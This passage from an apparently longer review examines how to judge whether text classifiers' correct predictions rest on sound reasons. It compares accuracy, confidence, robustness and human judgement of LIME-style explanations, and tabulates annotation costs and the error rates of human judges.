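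*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gives an example of how much the choice of text matters. The paper trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, to separate newsgroup messages about electronics from messages about cryptography. It labelled 92% of test messages correctly. For one message, LIME repeatedly picked the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper considered relevant, and the model looked very credible. For another message, LIME picked uninformative words. A reviewer who saw only one of these messages would have formed a strong opinion of the model, favourable or unfavourable depending on which message they happened to see.

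Even the explanation that seems credible is doubtful. "Sternlight" is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so those words may well come from one frequent poster. Ribeiro and colleagues found that this kind of clue would not generalize.

### From a plausible explanation to a trustworthy prediction

The "thus" in Cho's definition covers a long inference. To get from "this explanation is plausible" to "this prediction is right for the right reasons", one needs at least these premises:

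1. **The label is correct.** A labelled test set takes care of this.
2. **The explanation is faithful.** Cho and colleagues assume it, on the grounds that LIME and similar methods perform well. Tung and colleagues list it as a threat to their results and respond by trying three explanation methods. That would reveal whether the verdicts depend on the method, but all three could be wrong about the classifier.
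3. **The list can show the pattern.** A list of ten words leaves out most of the evidence when a prediction rests on fifty. Some patterns are not words at all. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sort shortcuts into occurrence, style and concept, and a classifier that responds to a style of writing may give each word only a small score.
4. **Words that look plausible are valid.** "Netcom" passed as relevant to cryptography.
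5. **The classifier uses the words properly.** As with "not" and contradiction, a high score does not show how the classifier combines a word with the rest of the text.

To reach Kästner's original definition, one would also have to assume that the pattern holds wherever people will use the classifier, and that the same is true of its other predictions.

A failing verdict also depends on faithfulness. An implausible list may misdescribe a sound prediction, or it may correctly describe a useful pattern that the reader doesn't recognise, like the lasting spam header. But developers are more likely to discover these mistakes, because a failing verdict gives them a reason to investigate. They usually stop investigating after a passing verdict, so a wrong pass can stay hidden until the classifier fails in use.

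In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues built an oracle for "trustworthiness" that needs far fewer premises. In a simulation with book and DVD reviews, they labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. A prediction then counted as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review. This oracle tests the classifier directly, so a misleading explanation cannot affect it. Its verdict can also differ from a reader's. If a newsgroup message contains both a telltale header and genuine evidence, and either would be enough for the label, the prediction does not change when the header is removed. It therefore counts as trustworthy, though a person who saw "Posting" at the top of the explanation might well reject it.

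The simulation worked because the researchers had decided in advance which features were bad. A developer with a real classifier has no such list and would want an easier way to tell that something is wrong.

### Accuracy on held-out data

Accuracy is the obvious candidate to replace the oracle, since developers already measure it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well it works with two versions of the newsgroup classifier, one trained on the original messages and the other on a copy with many of the words that would not generalize removed. They then collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and ran both classifiers on them.

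| Training data | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the first classifier, which does little better than chance on the web pages. Removing the shortcuts lowered held-out accuracy by 5.4 points because the held-out messages contained them too. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar problem in a medical dataset, where the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data.

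They also reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They added ten artificial features to review data, each appearing in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the final test data, the features were equally common in both classes. They then trained pairs of random forests until the two forests differed by no more than 0.1% in validation accuracy but by at least 5% in final test accuracy. It was therefore impossible to identify the better forest from the validation scores.

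One reply is to use better test data. The web pages exposed the bad classifier without anyone having to read an explanation. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) examine a training method based on a similar idea. It looks for relationships between text and label that stay stable across several data sources. They report that it rejects shortcuts even when the sources vary only a little, though features that carry real meaning require careful tuning.

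This is good advice, but following it requires labelled data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Web pages were a good choice here because they have no newsgroup headers. Another archive of the same newsgroups would still contain the headers, and a developer who has not yet noticed them has no particular reason to choose web pages instead. A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points, and some of that loss may be because people write web pages differently from newsgroup posts.

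Accuracy also does not identify which individual predictions rely on a shortcut. Two classifiers could both be 94% accurate even if one makes no predictions for bad reasons and the other makes thousands.

### Confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Unlike accuracy, it is available for every prediction without a true label. If predictions based on shortcuts tended to have low confidence, a developer could filter them out by rejecting low-confidence predictions.

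There is little reason to expect a classifier's confidence to reveal that it relies on a shortcut. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. A classifier that predicts "atheism" with 99% confidence whenever a text contains "Posting" is perfectly calibrated for the newsgroup archive, where that rule is right 99 times out of 100. Its confidence measures how reliable a pattern was in the data, so it is high for shortcuts, which were reliable there.

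Language models' confidence may also be too high to begin with. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) cites work in which pre-trained language models became more confident during training whether or not their predictions were accurate. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested models including GPT-4 and LLaMA2 on sentence pairs like those with "not" and "contradiction". The models' confidence rarely fell below 60%, and it exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin on datasets built around shortcuts than on ordinary ones.

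Tung and colleagues tested the relation directly, on about 8,000 correct predictions that people's judgements or annotations had sorted into trustworthy and untrustworthy. The results varied by dataset:

| Confidence | Share of predictions that were trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 76% to 99% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 49% to 91% |
| Below 0.8 | 51% to 92% |

In the top two rows combined, between 2% and 29% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 or more were untrustworthy. These percentages mean little without the base rate, which is the share of untrustworthy predictions across all confidence levels. The published counts give a base rate ranging from 2% for the bug reports to 38% for the mental-health posts. Keeping only the confident predictions therefore left the lowest share at 2% and reduced the highest from 38% to 29%.

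They then turned confidence into an oracle that labels a prediction untrustworthy if its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more untrustworthy predictions but also rejects more trustworthy ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of trustworthy predictions that pass against the share of untrustworthy ones that pass. Guessing at random gives a diagonal line, and a good oracle gives a curve well above it. Most of the curves were close to the diagonal. The one for bug reports was slightly better, and the one for a new set of predictions from six classifiers was below the diagonal, which is worse than guessing at random.

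The final comparison uses a threshold of 0.9, which gave the best balance overall. In the table, sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that the oracle passes, and specificity is the share of untrustworthy ones that it catches. The G-mean is the square root of their product, and an oracle that passes half of all predictions at random would score 0.5.

| Predictions | Number | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean |
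|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups and film reviews | 358 | 13% | 83.6% | 34.0% | 0.53 |
| Mental-health posts | 1,945 | 38% | 54.3% | 73.2% | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 9% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 0.62 |
| Bug reports | 2,232 | 2% | 95.9% | 20.0% | 0.44 |
| Six classifiers, new labels | 245 | 8% | 92.5% | 10.5% | 0.31 |

The published G-mean for the bug reports is 0.312, but the published sensitivity and specificity give 0.44, the figure shown here. The 0.312 is probably a copying error, because the last row has the same value.

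In the last row, confidence barely distinguished trustworthy predictions from untrustworthy ones. The oracle passed 92.5% of the trustworthy predictions and 89.5% of the untrustworthy ones. But that set had only 19 untrustworthy predictions, of which the oracle caught two (a specificity of 10.5%), so a few different cases could have changed the result considerably.

Confidence did better on hate speech, where it was clearly more useful than random guessing. But at that base rate, the threshold would flag about 184 untrustworthy predictions and about 1,066 trustworthy ones, so roughly six in seven flags would be false alarms. On all five sets, an oracle that called every prediction trustworthy would have agreed with the human labels more often than the confidence oracle did (91% against 64% for hate speech). These results also favor confidence, because Tung and colleagues chose the threshold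 using the same predictions on which they scored it.

High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is trustworthy. Low confidence is hardly evidence that it is untrustworthy, because there can be good reasons for it, such as a review that praises the acting but condemns the plot.

### Robustness

A prediction is robust if it stays the same when the text changes in ways that would not affect a human reader's answer. Testers often check this by replacing words with synonyms, which programs can do automatically. A prediction based on a shortcut may still pass such a test.

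Tung and colleagues give a counterexample in which a sentiment classifier built on BERT correctly labelled a negative Amazon review with high confidence. The review contained phrases such as "too slow", "rough patch" and "give up", but LIME gave the highest scores to words like "back", "the", "anything" and "through", which are unrelated to either class.

The researchers attacked this prediction with TextAttack, a program that generates altered texts designed to fool a classifier. They also altered the text by hand, making ten replacements from a dictionary of synonyms. For example, "back" became "end", "anything" became "whatsoever", "through" became "by" and "slow" became "obtuse". Some of these are poor synonyms, but the label stayed negative every time, so the prediction was robust by this test.

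Then they deleted some of the irrelevant words from the original review, and the classifier changed its label to positive. They also added "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review without changing its meaning, and the classifier labelled it negative.

The manual attack replaced "back", "the" and "anything", and the classifier kept its label without them. Perhaps the replacements also pushed it towards "negative", or other words in the review compensated for the loss. The researchers chose this review to make a point, so it doesn't show how often a prediction is robust but untrustworthy. It does show that a prediction can survive one kind of change and fail under another.

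Deleting "back" is itself a robustness test, because a human reader would still find the review negative without it and so the label should not change. A thorough robustness test would have caught the fault. But even a short review allows a vast number of deletions, and the researchers knew which ones to try because they had looked at the explanation. They had also already decided that "back" was not a proper basis for the label, or they would not have counted the changed label as a fault.

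Shortcuts can make a classifier more robust. If a classifier relied only on a newsgroup header, no change to the body of a message could affect the label, so the classifier would pass every synonym test that left the header alone.

Conversely, a prediction can be trustworthy but fragile. One of the classifiers labelled a film review negative when the review called the film's message "banal", and positive when Tung and colleagues replaced that word with "insipid". "Banal" is a good reason to call a review negative. If the original label depended on that word, the prediction was trustworthy, but it was fragile because the classifier had not learned how to treat a less common word with the same meaning.

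### Why people have to judge the reasons

Accuracy, confidence and robustness are all measured from the classifier's outputs. A classifier that relies on the header word "Posting" can give the same output as one that relies on "atheist" whenever a message contains both words. Telling them apart by their outputs requires messages in which the two clues conflict or one is missing, and a tester must already suspect the header to look for such messages. An explanation can reveal the reliance on the header to a tester who had not suspected it.

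How much this matters depends on how soon mistakes are discovered. If users report a spam filter's mistakes within hours, its measured accuracy on live mail will soon drop when a shortcut fails, so the operator can rely on that measure. Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned with other uses, such as medical diagnosis and terrorism detection, where acting on a bad prediction could be catastrophic.

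Someone or something still has to judge an explanation. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking where an oracle's authority comes from, meaning what one would cite to defend its verdict, and they argue that an oracle is only as trustworthy as that source. A tester who rejects a leap-year program can cite the rules of the calendar. There is no comparable rulebook for which words may properly make a film review positive, and writing one would mean settling the disputes over relevance, harm and generalization for every word in every context. That leaves people's knowledge of the language and the subject as the source of authority.

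Barr and colleagues note that one could define a human oracle as always correct, but correctness would then be subjective. Research on trustworthiness oracles comes close to adopting this definition. Tung and colleagues score automated oracles against people's labels, so the authority of the automated verdicts also depends on the people who supplied those labels.

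## How people check explanations by hand, and what each usable verdict costs

Researchers have used at least five procedures to collect people's judgements of explanations, which differ in what people see and what question they answer. People judge whether the classifier's reasons are acceptable in only some of these procedures. Tung and colleagues used the results of four of them to build their benchmark of 8,086 correct predictions, so "untrustworthy" means different things in different parts of the benchmark.

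### Guessing the classifier's label from a highlighted text

In Nguyen's forward prediction task, crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) saw a newsgroup message or a film review with ten or twenty words highlighted. They guessed which label the classifier had given the text, whether or not that label was right, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The texts included up to 50 for each of the four outcomes (correct and incorrect predictions of each class). Five workers judged each explanation, which gave 7,200 judgements on the newsgroup messages and 8,100 on the film reviews.

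Highlights that explain a prediction should help workers guess it. But when the classifier is correct, workers can ignore the highlights and work out the label from the text. Nguyen measured how often workers guess correctly without useful highlights by highlighting random words for comparison. The table gives the share of correct guesses with ten highlighted words.

| Texts | Random words | Words chosen by omission |
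|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, positive class, classifier correct | 66% | 65% |
| Film reviews, positive, classifier correct | 65% | 93% |
| Film reviews, positive, classifier wrong | 36% | 78% |

In the first row, the real explanation helped no more than random words. In the last row, it more than doubled the share of correct guesses, because the text itself pointed to the wrong answer. Nguyen concludes that the classifier's mistakes are the most revealing cases.

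Tung and colleagues discarded those cases because their oracle judges only correct predictions. They then converted the remaining guesses into votes. A correct guess with a confidence of 4 or 5 was a vote for "trustworthy". A wrong guess with that confidence, or a correct guess with a confidence of 1 or 2, was a vote for "untrustworthy". The verdict with the most votes won. Tung and colleagues do not say how they treated guesses with a confidence of 3, although most of Nguyen's workers chose 3 or 4.

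The result was 311 trustworthy predictions and 47 untrustworthy ones. Nobody asked the workers whether the highlighted words were a good basis for the label.

### Guessing the label from the words alone

Researchers can stop workers from relying on the rest of the text by hiding it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, showed workers only the 5 to 40 words that an explanation ranked highest. They replaced each hidden word with a dot, so workers could still see how far apart the visible words were. Workers then chose a label or answered "I don't know". The researchers used 100 film reviews and 100 news stories, and compared seven explanation methods with a random choice of words.

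With five words visible, workers identified the sentiment of 74% of the reviews when integrated gradients had chosen the words, and 25% when the words were random. LIME scored slightly below random words overall, 39.0 against 42.9, on an average that gives more weight to short lists. These scores may not reflect LIME at its best, because Lu and colleagues ran it with default settings, and Nguyen's deletion tests had already shown how much it depends on the number of variants.

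This task measures whether a list of words conveys the correct label. A list of newsgroup header words would fail, but a single obvious word can be enough, so a list of nine header words followed by "atheist" could still pass. "Spielberg" might also pass if the workers like his films.

### Marking the justifying words in advance

Annotators can also mark the evidence for a label before anyone has trained a classifier. For HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and marked the words that justified the label. For CAMS, the collection of social-media posts about mental health, annotators marked the phrases they had used to infer the cause of the writer's problem.

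Tung and colleagues compared these markings with the explanations of a classifier's correct predictions. If *E* is the set of words in the explanation and *G* is the set of words that people marked, then

explanation precision = |*E* ∩ *G*| / |*E*|.

A prediction counted as trustworthy if people had marked at least half of the words in its explanation, or five out of ten.

These markings are the closest thing to an answer key for a classifier's reasons, because a program can reuse them to check every new or retrained classifier. But nobody reads the explanations, so the rule can give wrong verdicts that a reader would notice. If annotators marked only three words in a post, a ten-word explanation cannot score above 0.3, and the prediction fails regardless of how the classifier made it. Marked phrases can cause the opposite error. If an annotator marked "ever since I lost my job", a classifier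 that relied on "ever", "I" and "my" would get credit for all three, unless someone had removed such words first.

The markings also depend on who made them. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that HateXplain's annotators scored 0.42 for agreement on the labels and 0.49 on the marked words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two experts who annotated 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments scored 0.75 on the labels and 0.62 on the marked words, though their task was easier because it had two classes instead of three.

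The usual way to combine the markings is to keep only the words that a majority marked. Keeping every word that at least one annotator marked would make *G* larger, so some predictions would change from untrustworthy to trustworthy and none would change the other way.

### Scoring an explanation against criteria

The software part of the benchmark comes from a study of bug reports. Users of a software project file "issues", which may report a bug or ask for something else, such as a new feature, and a classifier sorts them into bugs and non-bugs. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, published the plan in advance. Three researchers would each read every issue beside two explanations of the classifier's prediction, one from LIME and one from SHAP, a method that scores words using ideas from game theory. They would give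 each explanation +1, 0 or −1 on four criteria:

- **Related:** the important words have a clear relationship to the prediction, under a published definition of a bug.
- **Unambiguous:** none of the words has a mixed meaning, or all of them appear in their correct meaning.
- **Contextual:** the important words are related to each other in context.
- **Insightful:** the explanation gives some insight into how the classifier works.

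The finished study covered 3,090 issues from 38 projects. Tung and colleagues averaged each rater's scores for "related" and "unambiguous", and counted an explanation as trustworthy if the average was above 0 and untrustworthy if it was below 0. They then combined the raters' verdicts by vote. They give no rule for an average of exactly 0, which happens when a rater scores an explanation +1 for "related" and −1 for "unambiguous".

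Half of this score has little to do with shortcuts. Even if a classifier uses the word "connection" properly, in context, the explanation can make the word look ambiguous by listing it alone.

The benchmark has 2,232 verdicts from this study, of which only 45 (2%) are untrustworthy. The classifier's accuracy was 94.5%, so about 2,920 of the 3,090 predictions should have been correct. Tung and colleagues do not explain why the benchmark is missing the other 690 or so correct predictions. Many of them probably averaged 0 or split the raters, and if so, the benchmark is missing its borderline cases. In the extreme case that all of them were untrustworthy, the untrustworthy share would be 25%.

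### Guessing first, then judging

Cho and colleagues asked the question directly. Three of the paper's authors acted as judges and worked as follows.

1. A judge reads a text and the list of possible classes, and picks a class.
2. If the judge picks the wrong class, the researchers discard the prediction, without telling the judge.
3. The judge sees the ten highest-ranked words with their importance scores, and the same words highlighted in the text.
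4. The judge answers "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "undefined".
5. Another judge does the same. If the two disagree, the third judge also gives a verdict, and if all three differ, the researchers discard the prediction.

The guess at the start makes sure that judges read the text instead of reacting only to the list of words. It also uses up a large part of the sample:

| | Predictions |
|---|---|
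| Sampled | 501 |
| Discarded because a judge picked the wrong class | 139 |
| Discarded because the judges disagreed | 15 |
| Discarded by mistake | 19 |
| **Left** | **328** |
| Trustworthy | 293 |
| Untrustworthy | 21 |
| Undefined | 14 |

The 501 predictions came from eight datasets, or about 63 from each if the random draw was roughly even. The method produced usable verdicts for 51 predictions on Amazon reviews, which have two classes, but for only 27 on Twitter messages labelled with six emotions and 26 on the full newsgroup collection, which has twenty subjects. It therefore produces the fewest verdicts where people find the classes hard to tell apart.

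Shortcuts may also matter most in those texts. If a classifier correctly labels a text that a careful reader can't, it may be using a legitimate pattern that the reader doesn't know, or a shortcut such as a header. Discarding such texts could make a classifier look more trustworthy than it is. Nobody has tested this, although it would be easy to ask the judges for a verdict on the discarded texts too.

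Cho and colleagues expected most predictions to be trustworthy, so they used their own automated oracle to select the sample, taking roughly equal numbers that it had labelled trustworthy, untrustworthy and undefined. The 6% of untrustworthy predictions in the sample therefore doesn't show how common they are naturally. Even with this selection, they found only 21 untrustworthy cases, 14 of them in the three sets of reviews.

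Tung and colleagues used a similar procedure for the newest part of their benchmark. Three trained annotators guessed the label for each of 1,000 randomly chosen predictions from six classifiers, then judged a LIME explanation of it. The researchers kept a prediction only if both the classifier and the annotators chose the correct class. That left 245 verdicts, of which 19 were "untrustworthy".

They do not say why they excluded the other 755 texts. The six classifiers' accuracies average 89%, so wrong predictions probably account for about 110. If these annotators guessed wrong as often as Cho's judges did, and one wrong guess was enough to exclude a text, wrong guesses would account for about 340 more. That leaves about 300, perhaps because the texts were harder or the annotators were less practised than authors who had designed the task.

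### How much of the untrustworthy share comes from the procedure

The full benchmark looks like this:

| Part | Who supplied the judgements | What made a prediction untrustworthy | Predictions | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups and film reviews | Crowd workers | A confident wrong guess or an unsure correct one | 358 | 47 (13%) |
| Mental-health posts (CAMS) | Annotators who never saw the explanation | Fewer than half the words marked | 1,945 | 739 (38%) |
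| Hate speech (HateXplain) | Annotators who never saw the explanation | Fewer than half the words marked | 3,306 | 304 (9%) |
| Software issues | Three researchers | A negative average on two criteria | 2,232 | 45 (2%) |
| Six classifiers | Three trained annotators | A direct verdict | 245 | 19 (8%) |

Of the 1,154 untrustworthy predictions, 1,043 (90%) come from the two collections in which people marked words in advance. For those predictions, a program compared two lists of words, and no person judged the classifier's reasons. People judged the other 2,835 predictions with an explanation in front of them, and only 111 of those (4%) count as untrustworthy.

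The strictness of the word-matching rule cannot fully explain the spread, because the same rule gives 38% for the mental-health posts and 9% for hate speech. The mental-health classifier is only about half as accurate as the hate-speech one, and a weak classifier may well rely on worse evidence even when its prediction is correct. The annotators also marked phrases in one collection and separate words in the other.

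The procedures can disagree widely. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a newsgroup message as atheism, and the explanation ranks "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" highest, followed by "atheist" and six words like "the".

- Workers who see the whole message with these words highlighted will probably guess "atheism" with confidence, so the prediction is trustworthy.
- Workers who see only the ten words can get the label from "atheist", so the explanation passes.
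- If annotators had marked "atheist" and "belief", the explanation's precision is 0.1 and the prediction is untrustworthy.
- A rater might give 0 for "related", because part of the list fits, and 0 for "unambiguous", in which case there is no verdict.
- A judge who answers directly will see three header words at the top of the list and probably reject the prediction. Tung and colleagues observed that their annotators often did so when unrelated words had much higher scores than the rest.

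None of these researchers applied several procedures to the same predictions, so we don't know how much of the range from 2% to 38% comes from the procedure. Until someone does, we can't rank a classifier with 2% untrustworthy predictions under one procedure against a classifier with 8% under another.

### Times and payments

Nguyen paid $0.03 per judgement, which makes $0.15 for an explanation that five workers judged and about $459 for all 15,300 judgements. Few researchers publish how long a judgement took, but Lu and colleagues paid 330 yen for 100 tasks that took about 18 minutes. Each judgement therefore took about 11 seconds and cost 3.3 yen, or roughly two US cents. With five workers per task, each explanation took just under a minute of labour.

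Judging whole sentences takes longer than those quick guesses about a few words. For *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), three native speakers judged 2,082 items on Lancers, the crowdsourcing site that Lu and colleagues had used. The researchers allowed 30 seconds for each item and paid 1,250 yen an hour. The task for *PlaylistEval* (2026) took much longer. Crowd workers chose the better of two answers to a question about a video and justified their choice in at least 20 words. The median time was 7 to 11 minutes, and pay averaged $8.23 an hour.

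Hourly rates for crowd workers vary less than the time each judgement takes, so the price of a judgement depends mostly on how long the person needs to read and think. Workers earned $12 an hour for annotating interview quotations in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), and $10.50 an hour for judging explanations of text classifiers in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025).

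Image models offer a useful comparison. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested short descriptions of what individual units in a network respond to. For $0.06, a worker looked at 15 images and picked out those that matched a description. Two workers checked each of 90 images per description, so a thousand descriptions cost $720. Each judgement was cheap because a worker can see at a glance whether a picture contains a lizard.

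| Task | Who did it | Time per judgement | Pay per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an image to a description (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Crowd | Not published | $0.004 |
| Label a text from its top words (Lu and colleagues) | Crowd | 11 seconds | 3.3 yen |
| Guess a classifier's label (Nguyen) | Crowd | Not published | $0.03 |
| Judge an inference between sentences (*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*) | Crowd | 30 seconds (estimate) | About 10 yen |
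| Compare two answers and justify the choice (*PlaylistEval*) | Crowd | 7 to 11 minutes | $0.96 to $1.51 |
| Score two explanations on four criteria (Ledel and Herbold) | Researchers | 5 to 10 minutes (estimate) | Not published |

Only the last row gives a time for judging explanations of a text classifier against explicit standards. Ledel and Herbold estimated that time before the work began, at 258 to 515 hours per rater, or 33 to 66 working days. The rating actually took several months.

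### From a judgement to a usable verdict

A verdict costs more than a single judgement, because several people judge each prediction and the researchers then discard many of the results. In Tung and colleagues' study, three annotators each judged 1,000 predictions. Those 3,000 annotations produced 245 verdicts, or one for about every 12 annotations, and 19 untrustworthy cases, or one for about every 158.

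Neither they nor Cho and colleagues published their times, so the table uses a plausible range of 30 seconds to two and a half minutes for both. The lower figure comes from the Japanese study, and the upper is half of Ledel and Herbold's lower estimate for a pair of explanations. For the software issues, the table uses Ledel and Herbold's own estimates.

| Source | Annotations per usable verdict | Labour per usable verdict | Annotations per untrustworthy case | Labour per untrustworthy case |
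|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | At least 3 | 2 to 8 minutes | At least 48 | 24 minutes to 2 hours |
| Tung and colleagues, six classifiers | 12 | 6 to 31 minutes | 158 | 1.3 to 6.6 hours |
| Software issues | 4 | 21 to 42 minutes | 206 | 17 to 34 hours |

The figures for software issues include time spent on SHAP explanations and on the two criteria that Tung and colleagues did not use, so a team that wanted only their verdicts could work faster. Cho and colleagues' figures look low partly because they selected their sample to contain more doubtful cases. Their count also assumes two judges per prediction and no third opinions.

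Which column matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know what share of predictions is trustworthy can use every verdict, so the cost per usable verdict is the right measure. Someone looking for faults, or for examples of bad reasons to test an automated oracle, also has to pay for all the trustworthy verdicts along the way, so each bad example costs more when the classifier is better. At $12 an hour, an untrustworthy case would cost $16 to $79 in Tung and colleagues' set and $206 to $412 among the software issues.

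Those sums use a crowd worker's wage, but trained annotators judged the six classifiers and researchers judged the software issues. Researchers who label their own data don't usually count their time as an expense, so expert judgement looks cheaper in the published studies than it would be for a company that had to hire the experts.

Crowd workers can replace experts when the task needs only ordinary knowledge of the language. Most people know that "terrific" is praise, but judging whether "connection" is a good reason for calling an issue a bug requires understanding the software and the definition of a bug. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, and suggest recruiting experts to judge the specialist ones.

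Crowd work also needs supervision, which adds to the price. Nguyen gave workers a quiz at the start. After that, one in five items was a test question with a known answer, so workers saw 25% more items than the study needed. Lu and colleagues threw out submissions from anyone who finished 100 tasks in under two minutes or answered "I don't know" to all of them. By 2026 workers might also use AI tools, so the researchers who hired the Japanese annotators explicitly told them not to.

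## How often human judges get it wrong

A person who reads an explanation can accept a bad reason or reject a good one, and two people can disagree about the same explanation. To count wrong acceptances and rejections, researchers have to know in advance which reasons are bad, so most plant a fault in a classifier or make up some of the explanations. Disagreement is easier to measure because it needs no right answer, but it is a poor substitute for counting errors, since judges who agree may all be wrong.

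### Experiments in which people did well

The best-known evidence in favour of human judges comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

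The judges were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the regions that most influenced each prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow as a cue.

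| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This test was easy because the shortcut was a single visible feature, both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have rejected a good one.

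*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger husky and wolf experiment in which 242 people tried to predict a biased classifier's answers. It also describes a control to test whether any explanation would help by making people pay more attention. Uninformative explanations made people's predictions worse, which suggests that extra attention alone does not explain the benefit of good explanations.

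Ribeiro and colleagues also asked lay crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers, one trained on the original messages and the other on the cleaned ones. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six important words from each classifier side by side, and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The study tested two explanation methods with two ways of choosing the messages, with a hundred workers in each of the four settings. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four, even though it was less accurate on the newsgroups. They did much better when a program chose messages that covered many of the important words than when the messages were random.

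Choosing between two classifiers is easier than judging one, because a worker who sees header words in one list and religious words in the other only has to notice which list looks worse. In manual validation, a reviewer usually sees one list and has to decide whether it is good enough.

In a related experiment, crowd workers saw explanations from the worse classifier and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained it without those words and showed the new explanations to more workers, for three rounds in total. The resulting classifiers did much better on the religious web pages, which the workers had never seen. Workers removed about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers picked 174 of these, and all of them picked 68. Lay people can therefore be accurate and consistent when the shortcut is as obvious as a newsgroup header.

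### Planted faults that people missed

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave 54 people the more realistic task of acting as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps of the important regions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heat maps came from three gradient methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image. The table shows the median ratings for three of the classifiers.

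| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the methods, people rated the classifier that relied on backgrounds two points lower than the sound one. With integrated gradients, they rated the two classifiers equally. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for the faulty classifier did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong.

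That last result is a problem for a trustworthiness oracle, because its cases never include the wrong labels that helped these participants most. The effect may be smaller in other tasks, since Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people might rely less on the labels when they know nothing about the subject.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later tested whether it helps to know about the shortcut, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told a random half that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants again used the same scale to recommend or reject a dog-breed classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much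 a class depends on a concept the researcher has named. A control group saw only the predictions.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, not warned | Sound classifier, warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw no explanation gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Explanations lowered that rating somewhat, but none brought it below 3, the middle of the scale. The training images also lowered unwarned people's median rating of the sound classifier from 4 to 3, so they made people more doubtful without helping them tell the two classifiers apart.

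Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. TCAV can reveal a shortcut only if someone has already thought of it and collected examples, so this success doesn't show that people can find a shortcut nobody suspected.

Both of these studies used photographs, as did the husky experiment. Text may be easier to judge, because a list of words such as "Posting" names the evidence, while a heat map shows which part of a photograph mattered but not which feature of that part. Text may also be harder to judge, because a stray word appears in the same sentences as the real evidence and a reader can often imagine how it might have contributed, whereas the snow is plainly separate from the wolf.

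### Highlighted words in text

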